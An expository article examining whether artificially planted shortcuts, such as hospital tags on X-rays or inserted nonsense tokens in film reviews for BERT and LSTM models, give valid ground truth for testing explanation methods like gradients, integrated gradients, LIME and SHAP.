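# Do Artificially Inserted Shortcuts Behave Like Real Spurious Correlations? What Tests of Explanation Methods Establish

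## Why researchers plant shortcuts to test explanation methods

Explanation methods are techniques for identifying what a machine-learning model relied on when it made a prediction. Engineers use them partly to catch models that get good results for bad reasons. For example, a neural network may be trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, many of which come from one hospital that prints a small text tag in the corner of every image and whose patients mostly have arthritis. The network can score well by reading the tag and ignoring the joint. If it does, it will still score well on new images from the same sources but fail at a hospital that prints no tag.

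In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) start from nearly the same case, in which an engineer receives a finished model for use in a hospital and does not know that it relies on the tag. They ask whether an explanation method would let her find out. Researchers usually study this question by creating the fault on purpose. They add a tag to a clean dataset, train a model on it and see whether the method points to the tag. Because they planted the tag, they know the right answer and can check the method against it. How much this check shows about faults that nobody planted depends on whether artificial tags behave like accidental ones.

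### Shortcuts, attributions and faithfulness

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label (the answer attached to each example, here "arthritis" or "no arthritis") that holds in the dataset but not in the task the model should be doing. The tag is correlated with arthritis in the collected images but has nothing to do with the disease. Deciding that a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the subject, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, since the pixels alone can't establish it.

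A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain such a correlation without the model learning it, since a network may still use the joint even when many images contain tags. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes, so accuracy on similar images cannot show which rule the network has learned. The researchers could tell that it had learned position only after they moved the shapes.

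A natural shortcut is one a model learns from a feature already in the data. An inserted cue is a token, mark or pattern that researchers add so that it predicts the label. A real dataset altered this way is called semi-synthetic.

Most of the methods under test produce feature attributions (also called salience or saliency), which are scores meant to show how much each input feature, such as a word or pixel, mattered to a prediction. For an X-ray, the scores form a heat map. To be useful for debugging, the map should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. A heat map that highlights the knee joint would look plausible to a radiologist, but it would be unfaithful if the network actually read the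 tag.

The same distinction applies to the term "ground truth". *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features responsible for the label from those that influence the model's prediction. The corner of the film influences the defective network's prediction, although the features responsible for the label are in the joint. A debugging tool has to find the corner, so "ground truth" here means the features that a test assumes the model relied on.

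### How the methods produce an explanation

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value, much as an analyst of a linear model multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value. Text models represent each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), so both methods need a further step to combine the values for each word into one score.

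Gradients have a known weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. A network that the tag has already made certain of arthritis could have a gradient near zero at the tag for the same reason. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

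IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction for the input and the prediction for the baseline.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME hides random sets of words or image patches, records the prediction for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory and treats features as players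 who share a payout. In principle, SHAP switches features on one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. Thousands of pixels can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so practical versions approximate the average.

Two other families of methods produce something other than a heat map. For concept activation methods, the best known of which is TCAV, the user supplies a set of images that share a property, such as a hospital tag. The method finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates these images from others and measures how sensitive the arthritis score is to movement along it. Training-point ranking orders the training images by the estimated change in the model's error on a given test image if each had counted for more in training. If the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray all have tags,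 the engineer has reason to check whether the model relies on the tag.

These procedures can give different answers even when they all work as intended. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole result to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley approach assigns half to each variable, because neither can raise the minimum alone. The researchers call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". So an engineer with two conflicting heat maps cannot choose between them from the definitions, and she needs an outside check on which map will help her find a fault.

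### Why ordinary data has no answer key

If the engineer already suspected the tag, she could compare the model's predictions on the same X-rays with and without it, and would hardly need a heat map. Explanation methods are useful when no one has thought of the tag, but then no one can check whether they are right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) start from this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, arguing that on natural datasets the correlations the methods should uncover are unknown by definition. A heat map centred on the joint may mean that the network is sound or that the method missed the tag. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on heat maps for image classifiers, goes further and calls ground truth on real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined", since a model may rely on things that no person would expect.

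One substitute researchers have tried is agreement with human judgement. A radiologist draws a box around the joint, and the method scores well if most of the attribution falls inside. For the defective network, a wrong map that highlights the joint would score higher than the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg also object in principle that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users make better decisions does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decides.

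Another substitute removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction falls. This is still common, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a masking test among its standard faithfulness metrics. But an X-ray with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. Redundancy is a separate problem, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a logical OR. Suppose the hospital prints its tag in two corners and either is enough for the network. Removing one doesn't change the prediction, so that tag appears irrelevant. Some researchers retrain the model after each removal to avoid the unfamiliar images, but a retrained network may reach the same accuracy by using the joint, which would wrongly suggest that the original network never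 needed the tag.

### The insertion test in outline

Planting a cue replaces the missing answer key with one that the researchers wrote themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the procedure in six steps for text. Carried over to the X-rays, it goes like this:

1. Decide what kind of shortcut the method ought to find, and what form it will take: a text tag in the corner.
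2. Make a semi-synthetic training set by adding copies of real X-rays that carry the cue and a label to match. Make a test set in which every image has a cue that gives away the label.
3. Train one model on the altered data and another of the same design on the original data. On ordinary X-rays the two should perform about equally well.
4. Verify that the model trained on the altered data learned the cue.
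5. Run each explanation method on that model.
6. Score each explanation by how well it picks out the cue.

In this design, researchers verify the shortcut by testing two models on examples where the cue decides the label. The model that saw the cue in training should score close to 100 percent, and the model that never saw it should do no better than chance. The second result shows that nothing else in those examples predicts the label. Adebayo and colleagues instead use a spurious score. They take images that have no tag and that the model does not assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and measure the share that the model then assigns to that class. They treat a model as reliant on the cue if the score is above 0.85. A model that stays below 0.1 for every cue and class serves as a normal model for comparison.

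Researchers also score explanations differently. Bastings and colleagues count the cue words among the top-ranked words and measure how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. Zhou and colleagues compute the share of all attribution that falls in the altered region, and Adebayo and colleagues measure how closely a heat map resembles an ideal one in which only the cue is highlighted.

Bastings and colleagues reason that tests should keep real data, such as the X-rays, because a model in practice has to learn simple and complicated patterns together, and findings from wholly synthetic data may not hold for real datasets. Other researchers accept that limitation because artificial data are easier to control. The package *xaitimesynth* (2026), for example, generates artificial time series with a distinguishing feature at a recorded position, so that each study doesn't have to build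 its own. Zhou and colleagues compare this kind of testing to a unit test in software, and they advise developers to do a "dry run" of their chosen explanation methods on a model with a known fault before using them on the real one.

### Five assumptions

A good score in this test supports using a method in real debugging only if five conditions hold. The model must use the planted cue, and nothing else can affect its prediction. The researchers must know where the cue is, and the cue must resemble natural shortcuts. Finally, the person debugging must know what shortcut to look for or have examples that contain it.

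A cue's presence in the data does not guarantee that the model uses it. Even if every arthritic knee in the training images carries a tag, a network might find the joint easier to learn from, and a heat map that leaves out the tag would then be correct. The verification step is meant to rule this out. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies a stricter standard, accepting ground truth from synthetic data only when the researchers have also built the model by hand, because many different models can fit the same data equally well.

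It is harder to show that the network uses nothing except the tag. If pasting in the tag flips nearly every prediction to arthritis, the tag is sufficient, but the network may still use the joint when signs of disease are visible there. If it does, a heat map that highlights both the tag and the joint is faithful, yet a scoring rule that counts only the tag as correct would penalize it. Some designs, including that of Zhou and colleagues, change labels at random so that the original image loses its predictive value.

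Even when researchers know where they put the tag, it can be hard to say where an explanation should point. If every arthritic knee has a tag in the corner of the film and no healthy knee does, an empty corner is evidence of health, so the explanation for a healthy knee should point to that empty corner. A slight blur over the whole background raises a similar difficulty because it isn't confined to one small area.

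A planted shortcut may not closely resemble a natural one. The planted tag is sharp and always the same, and its purity, the share of examples containing the cue that carry the label the cue points to, is 100 percent. In a real hospital, the tag might also appear on images of healthy knees. Or the shortcut might be a faint difference in contrast between two scanners, mixed up with differences between their patients. Bastings and colleagues describe their inserted words as a proxy for shortcuts that occur in common language tasks, and they list among their limitations that other shortcuts might give different results.

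The last assumption is that the person using the explanation knows what to look for. A researcher who planted the tag picks a tagged X-ray, asks for an explanation of the arthritis prediction and looks in the corner. The engineer may have only untagged films from her own hospital, and she may mistake a bright spot in the corner for noise. TCAV can confirm that the model relies on tags if she thinks to collect tagged images and test them as a concept, while training-point ranking needs a tagged film to start from. Adebayo and colleagues build their study around this difference between a known and an unknown signal. A test that scores only tagged images does not measure it.

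### Two claims about transfer

When people say that the results of insertion tests transfer to natural shortcuts, they can mean that the ranking of methods stays the same or that their success rates do. Suppose method A gives the planted tag its highest score in 95 of 100 X-rays and method B does so in 60. The ranking transfers if A also beats B on shortcuts that nobody planted. The success rate transfers if A also finds those shortcuts about 95 times in 100. If A dropped to 40 and B to 20, only the ranking would transfer.

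The claim that success rates carry over to natural shortcuts is stronger than the claim that the ranking does, since methods that keep their success rates also keep their order. The ranking is enough for choosing the most useful method for a given type of shortcut, which is how Bastings and colleagues present the purpose of their protocol. An engineer who approves a model after looking at fifty clean heat maps is relying on the success rate, because she takes the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no fault. That inference is reasonable if the method finds 95 in 100 natural shortcuts but poor if it finds 40, even if no better method exists.

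Negative results also need evidence that they apply to real data. Zhou and colleagues take their mostly negative findings as grounds for doubt about debugging with attributions in general. But when a method misses a plain tag that the model demonstrably uses, we can conclude that it would do worse on subtler cues only if planted cues are easier to detect than real ones. They may be, but an artificial mark could also make a method fail in ways that an ordinary feature of the image would not.

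## When an inserted cue counts as ground truth

Researchers can fault an explanation method for missing a cue only after showing that the model relied on that cue. High accuracy on data that contain the cue is not enough proof, because a model can reach it by using several features at once.

### When the animal and the background both give the answer

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, and it classified 97 percent of them correctly. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that puts all the relevance on the background.

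The 97 percent shows that the background was enough to classify the pictures, but not that the network ignored the animals. The animals are also good evidence, since a network of the same design reached 94 percent on ordinary pictures of birds and dogs. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the altered data and found that it was highly accurate with the foreground alone, the background alone, or both. A map that highlights the dog's head may be faithful to such a model, but the highlighting would be scored as an error against the ideal map.

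Even a map that perfectly matched the ideal would be ambiguous. If it highlights the whole background and leaves the dog blank, the edge of the highlighted area traces the dog's outline, which the network may be using. Zhou and colleagues also raise this objection. They add that the cue most obvious to a person may not be the one a network learns most easily, since other researchers have found that networks tend to rely on textures.

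### Making the original image useless

Zhou and colleagues address this by weakening the link between the original image and its label before they add the cue. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which they call label reassignment. They then alter the images according to the new labels. In the X-ray example, every film with the new label "arthritis" would receive a tag, whatever the knee looks like.

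A short calculation gives the best accuracy that a network could reach without the tag. Suppose it reads only the joint and would get the original label right with probability q. It matches the new label if it was right and the label stayed, or if it was wrong and the label flipped:

accuracy = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

This accuracy moves in a straight line from 1 − r to r as q rises from 0 to 1, so it can never exceed max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.8, a network that reads every joint correctly gets 80 percent, and one that reads 90 percent of joints correctly gets 74 percent. If a network scores 95 percent on a large test set, it must be using the tag. At r = 0.5, the joint gives no information about the label, so a network without the tag gets 50 percent. For more than two classes, the researchers write down the probability of each change from an old label to a new one, and the largest of these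 probabilities is the limit.

The limit applies to expected accuracy, so a network could exceed it by luck on a small test set. At r = 0.5, guessing gets at least 12 of 20 images right about one time in four, but at least 120 of 200 right only about three times in a thousand, and at least 190 of 200 practically never. Zhou and colleagues had 100 test images per class and analysed models with accuracy above 95 percent, so luck is not a serious worry.

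How much an accuracy above the limit proves depends on r. At r = 0.8, a score of 98 percent proves that the network uses the tag, but it may also use the joint. At r = 0.5, nothing outside the altered region helps predict the label, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that a near-perfect model relies almost exclusively on that region. They acknowledge that other features might influence a model that is 95 percent accurate, but in no more than the remaining 5 percent of cases.

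The drawback of this certainty is that at r = 0.5 the X-rays no longer contain a medical task, because the state of the knee is unrelated to the label. The defective hospital network, by contrast, had a real disease to learn from and still learned to use the tag.

### Evidence from something missing

A model may rely on the absence of a cue, as with the empty corner on a healthy knee's film. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could learn to look only at the top and answer "negative" whenever it finds no watermark there. The correct explanation for a negative image would then be the empty strip at the top, but a test that accepts only the visible watermark at the bottom would reject it. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier tests, including the one with birds and dogs, often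 overlooked this possibility.

Their solution starts with the "effective region", the set of pixels that a given alteration changes in a given image. The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the alterations in the experiment, including those meant for the other class. In the example, it covers both strips. If a watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, the joint region covers the whole rectangle. Pixels outside it carry no information about which alteration the researchers applied, so a model's success above the limit can't come from them.

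The larger the region, the higher a map can score by chance. If the region covers 40 percent of the image, a map of random noise will put about 40 percent of its attribution inside, so a score means little unless it is compared with the region's size. Knowing the region also doesn't tell us which part of it the model used. Zhou and colleagues' watermark consists of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could recognise the letters without reading the digits.

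The same difficulty arises with graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a model that classifies graphs by whether they contain a small house-shaped pattern or a ring. The model learns to recognize only the house and answers "ring" by default when it doesn't find one. *DT+GNN* concludes that no part of the input should count as important for a "ring" answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which reviews such tests, lists among their pitfalls that an explanation method can't find a planted pattern the model never uses.

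The two lines of work differ on what counts as a correct explanation of an absence. A heat map can highlight the empty corner of an X-ray, but a graph without a house has no particular spot where the house is missing. A method may be right even if it doesn't highlight the ring in a graph or the visible watermark at the bottom of an X-ray, so researchers need to know which class the model treats as its default before they can mark the method wrong.

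### How much credit the cue deserves

At r = 0.5 the target is simple, since a near-perfect model should have all its attribution in the joint effective region. Once the original image also helps to predict the label, the researchers have to decide how to divide the credit. Zhou and colleagues try the Shapley value, with the altered region M and the rest of the image O as the players and accuracy as the payout. With two players there are only two orders to average:

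v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅)] + ½[a(M and O) − a(O)]

Here a(∅) is the accuracy with no information, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes. For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M and O) are both 1, and label reassignment limits a(O) to at most r. The two players always share a total of 0.5, the gain over guessing. If the original image is worth as much as it can be, so that a(O) = r, the calculation goes as follows:

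| r | Gain if the cue joins first | Gain if the cue joins second | Average | Cue's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The share in the last column, 1.5 − r, is a minimum because the original image may be worth less than r, for instance when the two classes are hard to tell apart. At r = 0.8, any share from 0.7 to 1.0 is consistent with the Shapley value, and at r = 1.0, any share of at least 0.5 is. A test can still reject a method that gives the cue 10 percent, but it can't show whether 60 or 90 percent is correct.

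The lower limit depends on a debatable definition, because calculating a(M) requires deciding what a model would do if it could see only the tag. Blacking out the rest of the film would create unfamiliar images, so Zhou and colleagues assume that the model cannot distinguish two films that look the same within the tag's region. They then compare its prediction for one film with the label of another. Because all tagged films have the same label, this comparison gives the model's ordinary accuracy even if the model ignores the tag. They call this result somewhat counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

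When r = 1.0 and the joint also determines the label, a(O) equals 1 by the same argument. The calculation then gives the tag a share of exactly one half, both for a perfect network that reads only the tag and for one that reads only the joint. An engineer would want 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. The calculation measures how useful each part of the film is for predicting the label, and in this case it doesn't reveal which part the network uses.

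Changing one feature at a time and watching the prediction would distinguish those two networks, but it gives neither feature any credit when either alone is enough for the prediction, as with the tag printed in two corners. The Shapley value would then divide the credit equally. Each method answers a reasonable question, and the network's behaviour doesn't settle which question is the right one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no standard value exists when r is above 0.5, and would accept any pattern in which the cue's share falls as r rises.

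Natural datasets nearly always fall in this undecided range. People collect knee X-rays because knees show arthritis, and a natural shortcut competes or combines with that evidence. The insertion test therefore has an exact answer key only when researchers have removed the competition that the hospital's engineer would face. Finding a cue at r = 0.5 shows that a method can find a model's only source of information, but not whether it could still find the cue alongside a real sign of disease.

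### What near-perfect accuracy leaves open

Bastings and colleagues keep the original task in their data and add examples, equal to a fifth of the dataset's original size, that contain the cue and a matching label. In these added examples, the original text agrees with the label only by chance, much as it would after label reassignment with r = 0.5. Their models scored at least 99.7 percent on nine test sets made up entirely of such examples, while models that had never seen the cue scored 50 percent. By Zhou and colleagues' reasoning, these scores prove that the models use the cue.

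Bastings and colleagues also infer that the cue words must be the most important ones to the model, but this needs further argument. The model has also learned to classify sentiment, since its accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changed, and it may still use sentiment when a cue is present. Suppose its score for a review is 10c + 2s, where c is +1 or −1 according to the cue, and s runs from −1 for a scathing review to +1 for a glowing one. A positive score means a positive prediction. The sign always follows the cue, so accuracy is 100 percent, yet with a positive cue the score still varies between 8 and 12 depending on the sentiment. A faithful explanation of that score should give the sentiment words some credit. Accuracy can't reveal their influence because it depends only on the score's sign.

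The same objection applies to label reassignment, although a model trained only on randomly labelled images is less likely to have learned anything else. Bastings and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring only the top of each ranking, so a method is not penalized for assigning the sentiment words some importance further down. They also repeat the evaluation on test sets where the cue always contradicts the review's original label, and report very similar results. If a model follows the cue even there, the cue outweighs all the opposing sentiment words together, which is good support for ranking a single inserted word at the top.

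The case for treating an inserted cue as ground truth is weaker when the cue has two parts. In one design by Bastings and colleagues, an indicator word determines the label only if a particular context word also appears. Every example in the test set contains both words, so a model that followed the indicator alone would also score 100 percent. They discourage this in training by inserting only one of the two words into some original texts without changing their labels, but neither of their accuracy checks tests whether the model has learned that both words are needed. If it hasn't, a method that ranks the context word low is correct but loses half the credit for that example.

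Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that networks sometimes ignore part of what researchers plant. They designed images with relevant objects at both the centre and the edge, and trained a network that reached 100 percent accuracy on them, but it used the objects at the edge and ignored those in the centre. The researchers object to the assumption that a model learns "all and only" the designed features.

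Like *XAI-Units*, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. In their main example, the network identifies several colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. Because they built every step, they know that each coloured pixel affects the output and that all of them count equally. This removes the doubt about what the model uses, but an untrained network provides no evidence about the shortcuts that networks learn on their own. Zhang and colleagues claim only that failing their test counts against a method. Passing it doesn't establish that the method is faithful on other models.

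### Useful features that predict nothing

A feature can be unrelated to the label and still improve a model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues, however, argue that relying on such features, for example a white border on randomly chosen images, can only harm performance. On their view, a good model's explanations should leave them out.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The label z is either +1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ doesn't help predict z, but a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly because the noise cancels. If z = −1 and η = 3, then x₁ = 2, which on its own suggests z = +1, but subtracting x₂ = 3 gives −1.

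Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model then uses age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Lighting can play the same role in images. For example, a network might use a blank corner of an X-ray to correct for the film's exposure, and an engineer who saw that corner highlighted could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

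Most attribution methods highlight suppressors. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 2 to the first feature and −3 to the second. Wilming and colleagues show that, in a more general version where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score, which can be higher than the other feature's. In the best linear model, the size of the suppressor's weight relative to the other feature's is the correlation times the ratio of the noise in x₁ to the noise in x₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. The suppressor also counts as important in tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy, because the model can't cancel the noise without x₂.

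Whether these methods are making a mistake depends on what it means to use a feature. If someone edits x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the model's output changes, and in that sense the model uses x₂. But if the noise changes, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues cite such cases to question the idea that a model bases its decision on a feature. They propose that a method should assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the label, a definition that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already built into a benchmark. Some methods, such as Pattern, meet this requirement in the two-feature example. Pattern measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for x₂.

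The requirement is too strict for finding out what the model computes, since x₂ enters the calculation and the model would be worse without it. Haufe and colleagues have a stronger case about debugging, because an engineer who removes a suppressor that looked like a shortcut on a heat map will damage a sound model. But their requirement wouldn't help her identify the shortcut, because the hospital tag and the diseased joint are both associated with arthritis in the data and would both pass. The mathematical results also come from a linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label.

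An inserted mark can become a suppressor if it covers part of the object, because the model may have to discount the mark to detect what is underneath. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the possible roles of a mark by using three training sets of cat and dog pictures. The same translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one set, on half of each in another, and on none in the last. They measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

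Models trained on the 80/20 data scored 92 percent on similar pictures but 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on both animals, which shows that they had relied on it. Models trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 89 percent on all three kinds of test data, so its presence alone did not lower their accuracy. This tests reliance while leaving every label correct and the animals fully informative, but it doesn't measure how much of any single prediction the watermark explains.

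The design also includes a control that the other experiments lack. A method that highlights the watermark for the 80/20 models may have detected the shortcut, or it may highlight any conspicuous mark. Comparing the results with those for the other two groups of models can show which explanation is right. The five methods that Clark and colleagues tried highlighted the watermark in all three groups.

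## Tests with artificial words in text

Text suits the insertion test better than images do in one respect: an inserted word has a definite place in the sentence and receives a single score, so researchers don't have to decide how far the cue's region extends. Bastings and colleagues used this advantage to compare more than twenty versions of four common methods: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME.

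### One review, three cues

Bastings and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a short film review that praises a charming and fun movie. It resembles the entries in SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. The model is BERT, a language model that Google trained on general text and that researchers then train further for a particular task. BERT reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers add two nonsense tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", to its vocabulary and insert them in one of three ways:

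- As a single token, zeroa makes any review negative and onea makes any review positive. The charming movie gets a negative label as soon as zeroa appears in the sentence.
- As a token in context, zeroa has this effect only if a further nonsense token also appears somewhere in the review. Without it, the review keeps its original label.
- As an ordered pair, the two tokens determine the label by their order. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative because zeroa comes first, and swapping the tokens would make it positive. A review with only one of them keeps its original label.

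The two-token cues imitate a natural shortcut. Sentiment models often rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in the text of a review, and the 3 means little without the words that follow it.

To make each added training example, the researchers draw a review at random, choose a label, and insert the matching tokens at random positions, with paired tokens no more than 50 apart. They add a fifth as many examples as the original dataset contains. They choose this number without tuning, to be large enough for the model to learn the cue and small enough to preserve its ordinary performance. Because the tokens never occur in the original data, no existing review contradicts the rule linking them to labels. Bastings and colleagues note that this makes the cue more significant to the model, so the test concerns unusually strong cues.

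They repeated the procedure on full-length IMDB film reviews, which are about ten times as long as the 20-token SST2 sentences, and on Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of which are toxic. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, they trained BERT and a much smaller LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. Both models passed the accuracy check, which shows that they use the cue but doesn't rule out that they also use other information.

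### Scoring a ranking

Each explanation method ranks the tokens in a review by importance. Precision@k is the share of the k cue tokens that appear in the top k places, averaged over the test set. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must read, on average, to find every cue token.

Suppose a method ranks the seven words of the ordered-pair review with onea first, "charming" second and zeroa third. One of the two cue tokens is in the top two, so precision is 0.5, and the rank is 3. If zeroa were last, precision would still be 0.5 but the rank would be 7. An engineer reading the first few highlights would probably find both tokens in the first case but miss zeroa in the second.

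### The best method depends on the model

The table shows the precision that Bastings and colleagues report for one version of each method. Each cell gives figures for SST2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, in that order. "Gradient L2" turns a token's gradient into a single score.

| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2, BERT | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
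| Gradient L2, LSTM | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, BERT | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, LSTM | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
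| LIME, BERT | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

With BERT, gradient L2 scores 0.99 or more on seven of the nine test sets, and no other method in the table beats it by more than 0.01 on any of them. With the LSTM, it scores lowest on seven of the nine. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past intermediate layers unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy. They recommend gradient L2 to anyone who uses BERT and suspects that a simple combination of words determines the label.

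All six of the LSTM scores near 0.5 come from two-token cues, where 0.5 usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. The mean ranks are consistent with this. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, a reader has to go about 50 tokens down the list, on average, to find both. The score of 0.37 for single tokens in Wikipedia comments is lower but less serious, because the mean rank there is 2, so the cue is often just below the top.

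A score of 0.5 would be correct if the LSTM used only one of the two tokens, which the accuracy check can't rule out. LIME, which hides words, provides some evidence against this. On the same LSTM, it ranks most of the cue tokens in the top two for both kinds of pair in SST2, with scores of 0.84 and 0.85. Hiding either token must therefore usually have affected the prediction, so gradient L2 missed a token that mattered. The evidence is weaker for the token in context in IMDB reviews, where LIME scores only 0.66.

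The ranking of the methods also changes with the cue. On the LSTM, three methods always find the cue in all three datasets when it is a single token. On SST2, integrated gradients scores 0.88 and gradient times input 0.76 when the cue is a token in context, but they score 0.71 and 0.92 when it is an ordered pair. On IMDB, gradient times input falls from a perfect score to 0.35 when a context token is added to the cue. Its mean rank there is 212, worse than the 161 for a random ordering, so at least one of the cue tokens must often rank near the bottom.

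Neither claim about transfer holds in general, even among inserted cues. The ranking of methods changes between two models that learned the same rule from the same data, and a success rate of 100 percent can fall to 35 percent when a second word is added to the cue. A natural shortcut will usually differ from the planted one in more ways than that. An engineer who suspects that her BERT classifier relies on a particular word or pair of words can still use these results, but she has little reason to trust gradient L2 on a different architecture based on them. If she had to choose one method for both models, LIME would be safer, since its score in the table never falls below 0.59.

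Bastings and colleagues computed all these results from one trained checkpoint and one run. The gap between 0.99 and 0.50 is probably too large to come from chance variation in training, especially since it recurs across datasets, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.71 may come from such variation.

### Small settings with large effects

A gradient method's ranking of tokens depends on how it combines the gradient values for each token's embedding into one score. Suppose the gradient for zeroa is (4, −4, 1, −1) and the gradient for "fun" is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 5.8 for zeroa and 1 for "fun". The mean gives 0 and 0.5, which reverses the order, because the positive and negative values for zeroa cancel.

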